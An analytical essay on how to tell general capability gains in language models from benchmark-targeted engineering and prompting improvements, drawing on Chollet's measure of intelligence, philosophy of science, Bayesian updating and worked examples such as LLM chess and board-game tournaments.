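# General capability or case-by-case engineering: how to tell what drives progress in language models, and whether the question can be tested

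## What counts as a general gain, a case-specific gain and a usability gain

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It can use this skill to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models every few months, and each usually scores higher than the last on published tests. Researchers disagree about what the higher scores mean. The new model may be more capable generally, including at work nobody prepared it for. Its developer may have trained it on the kinds of question the tests contain. Or the model may be no more capable than the last one, but a better interface or better instructions may help people get better results from it.

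One language model's skill at chess fits all three explanations. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text predictor adapted to follow instructions. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) reported that the model played good chess. Designers of earlier chess-playing networks had built in the board, the pieces, the legal moves and the goal, and then had the networks play against themselves. On its face, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's skill looks like a result of general ability, not of work aimed at chess.

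Some evidence points to case-specific engineering instead. In an appendix to a December 2023 research paper, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games in written notation, and that it had kept only games by players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who drew attention to the disclosure, thought this selection explained why no other company's model had shown any talent for chess by late 2024. The disclosure is about GPT-4, though, so applying it to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is an inference.

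GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, played chess worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but the blogger Dynomight nearly closed the gap by changing the prompts. Willison recounts that two changes helped most. One was giving the model three worked examples of a position with a valid move, and the other was having it repeat all the earlier moves before adding the next. The model itself stayed the same, so at least part of the original gap came from how the two models were prompted.

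These explanations correspond to three kinds of improvement. A *general gain* carries over to tasks the developer did not train for or prepare for. A *case-specific gain* is confined to the tasks the developer targeted and close variants of them. A *usability gain* makes it easier for people to get value from a model without enabling it to solve any new kind of problem. The chess skill would be part of a general gain if the same model also outperformed its predecessors at, for example, a regional card game that hardly anyone has written about. It would be case-specific if the improvement stopped at chess and closely related games.

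Usability gains can look like gains in ability, because a person who types a bare request and gets a bad move back will reasonably conclude that the model cannot play chess. A workable rule is to call a gain a usability gain if a skilled user could already get the same result from the older model. Dynomight got decent chess out of GPT-4o, so a later product that gives a beginner the same chess from the same model delivers a usability gain, however large the change feels to the beginner. A single release can contain general, case-specific and usability gains.

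### How developers train and test a model

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer adjusts a neural network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next fragment of a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that researchers didn't have to choose which data to use for pretraining, because they used all of it. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a problem, a person or a program grades the result, and the training procedure makes the steps that led to a good grade more likely next time. The model can take thousands of steps before it receives a single grade.

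The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining to heavy reinforcement learning on an already pretrained model, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 and large improvements in mathematics and software work. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, goes further. According to that article, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. SemiAnalysis is an outside source, and OpenAI keeps most such details private.

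Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of practice tasks, and somebody has to decide what they are. Developers call a set of such tasks, with the simulated setting and the grader, an *environment*. Sutskever told Patel he had heard that every company has teams producing new environments, and that these teams take inspiration, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests on which the finished model will have to look good. He offered this as a possible reason why models do so well on hard tests but, in ordinary use, fix one bug by bringing back another. His account is hearsay, though he is well placed to hear it, and if it is roughly right, it matters a good deal for sorting gains into kinds.

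These tests are mostly *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A benchmark score is much less meaningful if there is *contamination*, the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* explains why this is hard to rule out. Much of the training text comes from the internet, where many benchmark questions also appear, and developers typically do not release details of what they trained on. Researchers who reworded test problems slightly have seen scores fall dramatically. Sutskever's worry applies even without contamination, because a developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still build ten thousand practice tasks of the same type. The resulting score will be accurate for that type of task but weak evidence about performance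 on other types.

A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. A program that automatically adds Dynomight's three examples and the repeated list of moves is a very simple harness. Two people who test the same model with different harnesses can report quite different abilities.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is the most developed attempt to separate ability from preparation. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce as much skill as desired with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A chess engine, for example, is extremely skilled at chess but can do nothing else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

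Chollet grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game does not generalize, since its author covered every situation in advance. *Local generalization* means handling new examples of a known task, as an image classifier does when it labels a new photograph of a cat. *Broad generalization* means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the builders did not foresee. His examples are a fully self-driving car and a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Extreme generalization* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. The only known examples of systems that can do this are living creatures, especially humans.

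Novelty depends on whose point of view one takes. Machine learning researchers usually test generalization by holding some examples back from training and seeing whether the system copes with them. Chollet calls this *system-centric* generalization and thinks it too weak. His stricter notion, *developer-aware* generalization, requires that the situation be new to the developer as well. Suppose a company studies the sample questions of a logic test, writes a program that generates a million similar questions, and trains a model on them. The real exam questions will be new to the model but hardly new to the company, whose staff worked out the patterns and passed them on as training data. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzle tests Chollet built on these ideas, says that with task-specific knowledge of this kind, a score measures "the developer's cleverness".

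A case-specific gain is roughly one that disappears when the system is tested on tasks that are new to its developers. Most everyday evidence about language models shows only that a task was new to the system, and often doesn't show even that.

Chollet made the idea precise with *algorithmic information theory*, the branch of mathematics that measures how much information something contains by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take the shortest program that performs a given task at the required level. *Priors* are the share of that program which the system already holds before it starts on the task. *Experience* is the share that training then delivers, counting only information that is both relevant and new to the system. *Generalization difficulty* is the share that one could not get from the starting state together with the shortest program that does perfectly on the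 training examples. The system has to come up with that part itself. In symbols, and in slightly simplified notation:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · sum over curricula C of ( p · GD / (P + E) ) ]

Here θ is the skill level the system must reach on task T, and ω is a weight for how much the assessor values that task. A curriculum C is a course of training that brings the system to the required level, and p is its probability. GD stands for generalization difficulty, P for priors and E for experience. Without the averaging and the weights, each task contributes skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

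Sutskever described the difference between general and case-specific gains informally to Patel, using two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel picked the second. Sutskever agreed and said that current models are like the first student, but even more so.

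Applying the formula to invented numbers leads to the same conclusion. In this example, the shortest good program for some task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. To keep the example simple, what the developer built in does not overlap with what training supplied.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Built in beforehand (priors) | 500 bits, or 0.5 | 100 bits, or 0.1 |
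| Supplied by training (experience) | 400 bits, or 0.4 | 200 bits, or 0.2 |
| Left to work out (generalization difficulty) | 100 bits, or 0.1 | 700 bits, or 0.7 |
| Skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.1 |

A benchmark would show a tie, but on Chollet's measure System B is 21 times as intelligent as System A. An assessor who knew about the training data but not about the developer's contribution would mistake the 500 bits built into System A for generalization by the system. System A's generalization difficulty would then rise to 0.6, and its result would become 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.35. System B's would become 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 3.6, which is less than 3 times as high.

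Nobody can run this calculation on a real language model, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a job and developers keep their training data private. But a rule for fair comparison still holds: if two systems are equally skilled at equally novel tasks, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue that discusses Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but reasonably doubts that such a broad concept reduces to it.

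For judging progress there is a further snag, and I think people on both sides of the argument trip over it.

Suppose a developer adds a great deal of varied text to a model's pretraining, and the new model can do many tasks nobody had in mind. By the definition above, that is a general gain. It need not be a gain in intelligence on Chollet's formula, because whatever in the extra text bears on those tasks also enlarges the denominator. In *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a 2024 conversation with Patel, Chollet said that a bigger store of patterns raises a system's skill, usefulness and scope of application, but not its intelligence. Someone who accepts this can still expect a lot from the next model.

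### Patches, piecemeal work and broad training

Chollet also argues that the visible improvements come from developers fixing individual failures. In his textbook, Deep Learning with Python, he recalls that for a few months after ChatGPT's release, the model would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The web is full of the trick question in which both weights are one kilo, and the model repeated the familiar answer regardless of the numbers. It also gave the standard answer to altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle about three doors. These prompts later stopped failing, and Chollet's explanation is that developers special-cased them. He writes that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and suggesting better answers as training data. He calls the process a game of whack-a-mole because the underlying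 weakness remains, and adds that even a patched prompt fails again after a small change.

The passage gives no source for the figure of 25,000 and no measurements of how often patched prompts fail when reworded. The disappearance of the feathers error is weak evidence on its own, since a model that had become better at reading questions would also stop making it. The head count describes the work put in but doesn't show how far the effect of each correction spreads. Correcting a thousand trick questions might teach a model just those answers, or it might make the model somewhat more attentive to numbers in general.

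Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes similar work but draws a milder conclusion. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* he says early language models could serve many purposes because the public web covers so many topics. Once developers had used up most of the open web, progress became more laborious. To improve a model in one programming language, or in a niche of medicine or finance, researchers find or generate a lot of relevant data, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments in which it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks.

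Ng points out that people generalize much further than models do, and from much less. Yet he expects progress to stay rapid, because piecemeal improvements add up and models do generalize to a limited degree beyond what they were trained on. He doesn't estimate that degree, though it largely determines how much work further progress will take. If each round of work improved only its own niche, the work required would grow with the number of niches. Later rounds would start from a higher baseline if each round also improved neighbouring niches a little.

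Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about this than Ng. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, he argues from the history of pretraining. Early language models were trained on small, narrow collections of around a billion words, mostly literary text, and getting better at one corpus of fan fiction did little for other kinds of writing. Models began to generalize when researchers trained them on a broad scrape of the internet, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going the same way. On this view, a growing collection of practice environments can produce a general gain, even if each environment on its own looks like a case-specific fix.

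GPT-2 is a real precedent, but it does not isolate the effect of more varied text, because the model was also larger than its predecessor and learned from more text. Whether training on graded tasks works like training on the whole internet is a separate empirical question. The internet also contained a great deal that no developer would have thought to include, which is less true of a set of environments that a team designed one by one.

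Patel put a version of Amodei's view to Chollet, using Google's Gemini 1.5 as an example. Google had given the model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language that had fewer than 200 living speakers and was absent from the model's training data, and the model could then translate into that language. Patel took this as a sign that pretraining had made the model quicker to learn new things. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a template from its training data, and he pointed out that language models at the time did poorly on his ARC puzzles, which children could solve. Chollet may be right, but his explanation could fit almost any success after the fact unless someone says beforehand which templates the model has and where they stop working.

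### Breadth as a matter of degree

Patel and Chollet were closer than their exchange suggests. Patel proposed that abilities lie on a spectrum and that language models already cover its earliest part, and Chollet said he thought so. Chollet also accepted that bigger models have more reusable building blocks and so learn new patterns from fewer examples, as long as the new patterns resemble the old ones. Their remaining disagreement is about how much a task can differ from the training data before this benefit runs out.

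Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, provide part of a method for measuring this. They propose evaluating *generality*, defined as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated range, instead of searching for a hidden property called intelligence. Because two models with the same average can fail on different tasks, one only on the hardest and the other on trivial ones, they also plot success against task difficulty. They then measure the spread of that curve, and count a model as more general when its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks and drop off sharply as difficulty increases.

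A developer could get a model to perform well on a wide range of tasks by training it separately for each one. Chollet made this objection to Patel when he said that generality is not "specificity scaled up". A description of a gain therefore has to include the work behind it. The useful measure is *transfer*, the improvement on one task that comes from training on another, relative to the amount of targeted work. The more a gain transfers per unit of that work, the broader it is.

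An invented comparison shows why an account of a gain has to include the work that produced it. Two developers each spend 1,000 expert-days on improving a model, and a benchmark covers ten professional fields. Developer A puts all the days into tax accounting, and its model gains 20 points there and 4 points in each of the other nine fields, an average of 5.6. Developer B puts 100 days into each of the ten fields, and its model gains 5.6 points in every one, which gives the same average. In five fields that neither developer worked on, A's model gains 4 points and B's gains half a point. A's work therefore produced eight times as much transfer, even though B's even gains on the benchmark look more like a rise in general ability.

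In B's pattern, scores rise together because the developer worked on everything at once. The research organisation Epoch AI calls this the contingent account of why benchmark scores correlate. The alternative is a deep account, in which one shared ability raises all the scores.

A gain also tends to shrink as tasks become less like the one practised, so a single number for breadth is a simplification. Work on tax accounting might help a lot with bookkeeping, a little with contract law and not at all with chess. A purely case-specific gain drops to nothing just beyond close variants of the practised task, while a very general one declines slowly, and most real gains presumably fall somewhere between. Targeted work can be counted in expert-days, money or the number of practice tasks, and the ranking of two gains may depend on the choice. Pretraining on the whole web involves almost no targeted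 work for any particular task, which is why its gains look so broad by this measure, but a developer can still add some. OpenAI's rule of keeping only the chess games of players rated above 1800, which outsiders learned of from an appendix, took little work and may have improved chess performance a good deal.

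## What would make the distinction falsifiable

Two people can agree on what counts as a general or a case-specific gain and still explain every new result to fit their own view. A sceptic of general capability can say that a model passed an unfamiliar test because its developer trained it on something similar, while an enthusiast can blame a failure on a bad prompt. Either explanation may be right in a particular case. But people who can explain every possible result this way never have to change their minds, and their predictions don't tell us much. Philosophers of science have studied this problem for about a century, and most of their conclusions apply to language models with little adjustment.

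### What a test can refute

Karl Popper, in The Logic of Scientific Discovery (1934), required scientific statements to be *falsifiable*, meaning that they must rule out some possible observation. The claim that all swans are white is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, even though no number of white swans would prove it. So is "This model adds any two ten-digit numbers correctly", since one wrong sum would refute it. "This model's skill at chess is case-specific" is not falsifiable until the speaker says what it rules out, for example by predicting that the model will do no better than its predecessor at ten board games invented after its training ended.

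One theory Popper considered unfalsifiable was the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who jumps in to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour the theory would not fit. A sceptic about language models has the same problem if they attribute every success to training data and every failure to a lack of understanding.

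Real tests are more complicated than the swan example, because a prediction never follows from one claim alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics experiments in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general. For example, the claim that a model can reason about unfamiliar puzzles implies a good score only if the puzzles really are unfamiliar, the prompt explains the task, the software passes the answers along intact and the grader marks them correctly. A bad score shows only that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false.

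A good score has the same weakness. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to be new to whoever attempts them, but he had not foreseen solvers trained on the whole internet. In *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, the slides for a workshop talk, Chollet (2023) noted that most language models' training data included ARC solutions from GitHub. With simple prompting, the best models of the time solved roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the test puzzles, and he wanted researchers to find out why. Developers might be able to scale up crude reasoning, but if the models were relying on memorised patterns, developers would have to keep patching their failures indefinitely. The practical answer to Duhem is to test the supporting assumptions separately, for instance by searching the training data for the puzzles or by giving people the same instructions the model gets.

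After a failed prediction, people can also change one of the supporting assumptions, and sometimes they should. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without an extra planet. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged such revisions by their record over time. He called a research programme *progressive* if its revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain results that are already known.

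The explanation "the developer patched it" can be a revision of either sort. Chollet's complaint that patched prompts break again after small changes can be tested, and he adds in his slides that a patch takes a week or two to appear. Anyone could check both claims by keeping a list of failed prompts, retrying them every week and altering the ones that begin to work. The explanation "the prompt was bad" can be just as productive, as when it led Dynomight to the prompts that improved GPT-4o's chess.

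Even a correct prediction may be weak evidence for a claim. The philosopher Deborah Mayo says a claim has passed a *severe* test if the test would very likely have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent on a professional exam whose past papers are all over the web. General ability would explain the score, but the test was not severe, because a model that had merely absorbed the past papers would probably have got 90 per cent too. The same score on an exam written from scratch after training ended would be stronger evidence. Severity matters just as much for failures. One bad chess move after a bare prompt is weak evidence that a model can't play well, because a model that plays decently with better instructions may make the same move.

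### The dispute over deep thinking

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how hard these standards are to meet. In April of that year, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers in 2027. The programmer Taylor Lunt thought this was far too fast. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) lists his dated forecasts and explains why he expects language models to level off.

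Lunt's main reason was a distinction between shallow and deep thinking. Shallow thinking is recall plus simple step-by-step processing, which for him includes all arithmetic, however complicated. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections, as in a clever joke or a brilliant idea. His follow-up post, *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, describes deep thinking as producing new "critical insights" and shallow thinking as using the ones a system already has. He compares this to Go, where discovering good strategies from scratch takes far more computation than playing well once one has them.

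Lunt argues that all the recent gains are in shallow thinking. He says benchmarks don't show this because a model that has seen millions of olympiad-style problems can solve another one by recall and simple processing. His distinction between shallow and deep thinking differs slightly from the one between general and case-specific gains. A model that improved at every shallow task, including many its developer never thought of, would have made a large general gain without any progress in deep thinking.

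A reader replied that Lunt, like any sceptic, had to explain how this obstacle differs from the ones that models have already got past. It isn't enough to point out that the things models can't do are unlike the things they can do, the reader argued, because the same was true before each earlier gain. The reader cited the research organisation METR, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before models fail at it half the time. According to the reader, this length had doubled every 7 months for early models, every 5.7 months after GPT-3.5 and every 4.2 months after o1. The reader held arguments from a model's architecture to the same standard, since many of them have failed, and even a sound proof tends to show only that a model can't do a task by one particular means.

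Lunt answered that he had named the difference: deep thinking belongs to another class of difficulty, in which the work grows explosively with the size of the problem, and models had always been bad at it. He admitted that he couldn't prove any of this, and that the only way he knew to measure deep thinking was personal judgement, which was not convincing. He suggested that whatever makes a task require deep thinking also makes it hard to score, so such tasks don't get into benchmarks. Until somebody devises a measure, he argued, nobody can say he has been proved wrong.

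Lunt is right on that narrow point. A trend in one quantity is weak evidence about another that nobody has measured, and researchers do tend to build benchmarks out of tasks they can score. The reader's appeal to past failures is also biased, because as long as progress continues, every forecast of a plateau that has come due will have been wrong, even on the day before a plateau begins. The record is a good reason to want a better argument from the next sceptic, but it can't show that there is no obstacle.

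The reader's more serious objection is right. Lunt's claim has not been refuted, but that counts for little because nothing could refute it. His definitions let him classify a task after he has seen the result, so if a model solves a problem, he can conclude that the problem needed only recall and simple processing. He described benchmarks as things like completing a single word of code or solving arithmetic problems, but they must include more than that. By the reader's figures, models had gone from 36-second tasks to 29-minute tasks even before developers turned to heavy reinforcement learning.

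In a footnote to his forecasts, Lunt also says that language models have already levelled off, and that progress in reasoning and in acting over many steps has hidden this. A contributor to *AI 2027* objected that better reasoning and longer unsupervised work looked to them like gains in general intelligence. If those don't count, Lunt needs to say what would. He also forecast that models would not produce funny new jokes or important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". Another reader pointed out that "by accident" doesn't mean much for a system that picks its words partly at random.

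In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) asks both sides to justify their claims. Someone who claims that a machine will do anything a person can do has to show it, and can't just point out that nobody has proved it impossible. But Carlini suspects that once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, someone who expects it to stop should also explain why.

Lunt then tried to build a measure. A reader had suggested a yearly tournament on newly invented board games, and had said in advance that they would change their mind and expect advanced AI to take longer if GPT-4 turned out almost as good as GPT-5. Lunt's *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* (2025) reports a small version with six players and six games, in which each pair of players met once at each game, for a total of 90 matches. The players were four OpenAI models, a program that made random legal moves, and a team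 of five friends and relatives who took turns. The games were chess, Go on a small board, Connect 4, and three new games Lunt designed, each related to one of those.

He predicted that the models would differ less from one another on complex games than on simple ones, because successive models had improved mainly at shallow thinking. He also expected them to do worse against people on the complex games, and worse on the invented games than on the classic ones, where they could use memorised strategies. Adding up his results gives the following points, out of a possible 10 for each pair of games:

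| Games | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and its relative (complex) | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Small-board Go and its relative (middling) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Connect 4 and its relative (simple) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The gap between the oldest and newest model was 5.5 points on the complex games and 7 on the simple ones, which Lunt took as mild support for his prediction. But the gap was widest, at 9 points, on the Go games, which he had placed in the middle for complexity. That doesn't fit the idea that the models' gains shrink as games get more complex. Each figure is also based on only ten matches. The comparison with people supported his prediction more clearly, because people outscored every model on the chess games, while GPT-5 won all its matches on the simple ones.

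Lunt's prediction about memorised strategies failed. The four models together scored 28 points on the classic games and 30.5 on the invented ones. Lunt acknowledged this and attributed it to GPT-5 not having memorised enough chess to matter. He may be right, but he offered that explanation after seeing the results, which are some evidence against the view that the models play from memory.

When a reader remarked that the models did seem to be improving at complex games, Lunt replied that such games need both kinds of thinking and that he had only predicted a smaller improvement than on simple games. That was true, but he had not said how much smaller, so he could attribute almost any smaller improvement to shallow thinking.

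### A rewording for every query, a prompt for every task

Chollet's slides also contain a claim that sounds bolder than Lunt's. The claim is that for any language model and any query that seems to work, the model will fail on some equivalent rewording that a person would readily understand.

To refute the claim that every working query has an equivalent rewording that fails, someone would have to find a working query and show that none of its equivalent rewordings fail. Ten thousand successful rewordings would not be enough, because the next one might fail. Confirming the claim is no easier, since a failed rewording confirms it for only one query. Philosophers have long known about this problem with sentences of the form "for every A there exists a B". Carl Hempel's example was that for any substance there exists some solvent. Nobody can test every substance, and a substance that resists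 a thousand liquids might still dissolve in another.

The claim could also be true for a trivial reason. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. If a model errs once in a thousand attempts whatever the wording, a tester who tries 1,000 rewordings has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, and with 5,000 rewordings the chance is above 99 per cent. People would also make mistakes if they had to answer 5,000 versions of a question.

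Limiting the search deals with both problems. For example, a tester could collect 200 queries that a model answers correctly in at least 19 of 20 runs, and give a person 50 tries at rewording each of them. A rewording would count as a break if three other people agreed that the meaning was unchanged and the model failed in at least 10 of 20 runs. Someone who holds Chollet's view could predict breaks for at least 180 of the 200 queries, and would be wrong if the testers found only 90. The original sentence could still be true, since a fifty-first try might have worked, but users could no longer learn much from it about what to expect.

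Testers can also use random sampling to put a limit on a model's failure rate. If 300 rewordings drawn at random by a fixed procedure all work, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 drawn in the same way would fail. If a new model had a lower failure rate than an old one on many kinds of query that nobody had prepared for, that would be evidence of a general gain, even if both models still failed on some queries.

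On the same slide, Chollet gave the optimist's reply, that the models are more capable than people think and users are just "holding them wrong". Taken strictly, this means that for every task a model fails, some prompt or harness would make it succeed. This claim has the same form as the one about rewordings, and no finite number of failed prompts can refute it. It's also trivially true if the prompt may contain the solution.

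This reply is common in ordinary disputes. In January 2026 Lunt described asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 how to give a new icon the same line thickness as an old one. The model answered that it was impossible to change the new icon's thickness and suggested altering the old one instead. It gave the right method only after he told it that its answer was nonsense. Lunt thought a person who answered like this would deserve to be fired. A reader found Lunt's account of the request slightly unclear and thought a person might have made the same mistake, depending on how Lunt had phrased it. Either could be right, and we can't tell which without trying the exact prompt on a few people.

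Luck can support an enthusiast's view of a model as easily as a sceptic's. If a model guesses at random on a question with four possible answers, and a tester tries 20 prompts that each produce a new guess, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one prompt produces the correct answer. To guard against this, testers can choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another, with a limit on how many prompts they may try. It is often reasonable to suspect that a model failed because of the wrong harness, but anyone who says so should provide a better harness and test it on new questions.

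### How much a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the cost of a flexible hypothesis easy to calculate:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if the skill is general ÷ chance of this result if it is case-specific)

Suppose two people think a model's new skill is equally likely to be general or case-specific. They agree that the model would pass a certain test with probability 0.8 if the skill is general and 0.2 if it is case-specific. A pass multiplies the odds that the skill is general by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1/4, which lowers the probability to 20 per cent.

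Suppose the model passes, and the sceptic then says that developers now train on so much material that even a case-specific skill would have passed with probability 0.8. The factor becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and the odds don't change. A failure would have been uninformative too, because its probability is now 0.2 on either hypothesis.

| Chance of a pass if the skill is case-specific | Belief in a general skill after a pass | After a failure |
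|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

The enthusiast can also spoil the test, by blaming failures on bad prompts. If bad prompts are so common that a model with a general skill would fail with probability 0.8, then it would pass with probability 0.2, no more often than a model with a case-specific skill, and a pass would no longer be evidence of general skill. In practice, people tend to assume a high chance of passing when the model passes and a high chance of failing when it fails. If both are 0.8, they add up to 1.6, but the probabilities of passing and failing the same test must add up to 1.

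It can still be right to revise a probability after the result. If somebody finds the test questions in the training data, a case-specific skill would have been enough to pass, so the test was weak. The sceptic then has evidence that doesn't depend on the score. But a sceptic who says "They must have trained on it" with only the score as evidence is making the kind of revision that Lakatos would call degenerating if it became a habit.

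People with different starting points can also come to agree, as long as they accept the same probabilities for each result. A sceptic who starts out giving a general skill a 10 per cent chance would raise that to 31 per cent after one pass and 88 per cent after three. This assumes the tests are independent. If the same team took all three from the same public website, one leak could explain every pass, and the second and third would add little evidence.

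### Block's lookup table

All these tests use a model's behaviour as evidence, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in Psychologism and Behaviorism (1981) that behaviour can never be enough. He imagined a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place within the time limit. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person for the whole session, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

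If a machine like this could exist, no score on a test of limited length could distinguish it from a system that works out its answers. The two would differ only after the time limit, when the table ran out of answers. So behaviour alone does not logically settle whether an ability is general.

The objection is much weaker if the machine's size is limited. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. At that rate, a judge could type about 2^500, or 10^150, sensible messages of 500 letters, and the table must contain a reply to each. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. A language model with a trillion internal numbers of 16 bits each can hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is far too few to store the table.

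Arithmetic gives an example closer to real tests. Chollet showed one program that returns 4 for two plus two, another that looks up two plus *x* in a list, and a third that adds any two numbers with a few lines of code. An outsider can't tell the second program from the third wherever the list has correct entries. His slides also give GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers as 59 per cent. Even a perfect score would not have ruled out a table, because there are only 810,000 such pairs and their products fit into about 2 megabytes. Ten-digit numbers form about 8 × 10^19 pairs, and storing their products would take about 300 million times the capacity of the trillion-number model. A model that reliably multiplies random ten-digit numbers without a calculator must therefore be using some procedure.

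Limits on data help in a similar way. Questions written after training, or drawn from an enormous range of possibilities, rule out plain lookup, because a model can't have copied an answer that wasn't in its training text. They don't rule out that a developer taught the model a good method for multiplication and nothing else. Such a model contains no table of products, but its gain may not extend beyond multiplication.

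Lunt suggests a possibility between a table and a general ability, in which a language model holds hundreds of half-formed versions of the same rule. It could learn that correlation is not causation in psychology and learn it again, separately, for software experiments. Unlike Block's machine, this possibility can be tested. If Lunt is right, training a model not to confuse correlation with causation in psychology should do little to correct the same mistake in software experiments.

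Carlini thinks it doesn't matter whether a system understands what it does. Nobody asks whether Stockfish, the strongest chess program, understands chess, because its moves are good. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants good moves, but the mechanism matters more when predicting how a model will do on a task it hasn't been given yet.

### Terms to settle before a test

Carlini once believed, wrongly, that training on next-word prediction could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit to a specific line and to admit a mistake if a model crosses it. He also asks people who are unimpressed by today's models to write down the least impressive demonstration that would convince them, and to reread the note in a year or two. He applied the same rule to the optimistic story, saying he would become much more sceptical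 of rapid self-improvement if a year or two passed without a paper or product that showed how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is better than its old one at learning unfamiliar games, and a sceptic thinks the improvement is limited to games the model has practised. To test this fairly, they first have to agree which tasks the claim covers, such as two-player board games with no chance or hidden information and at most two pages of rules. After the developer has finished training both models, a neutral organiser pays designers to invent 200 games of this kind and selects 40 at random, so neither side can choose games that favour it.

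The two sides also have to agree on what preparation to allow. Training on chess and Go might be acceptable, while practice on a million computer-generated board games would fail Chollet's developer-aware standard. Nobody can tell from the model's answers how it was prepared, so the sceptic has to take the developer's word unless the developer opens its training records to the organiser.

Both models then use the same harness, with the same thinking time and number of attempts. The developer may tune the prompts for each model on ten extra games that don't count towards the result. Since both sides have accepted this arrangement, neither can later blame the harness for the result.

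Say the two models play a match at each of the 40 games, with a tie-break if necessary, and the new model has to win at least 27 matches. If it is no better than the old one at unfamiliar games, it has about a 2 per cent chance of passing. If it is good enough to win 80 per cent of such matches, its chance is 98 per cent. This makes the test severe in Mayo's sense, and by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds of an 80 per cent win rate, as against no improvement, by about 50. But a model that would win only 60 per cent of matches, a modest improvement, would pass only about one time in five. The two sides therefore need to decide how large a gain they care about before they choose the number of games.

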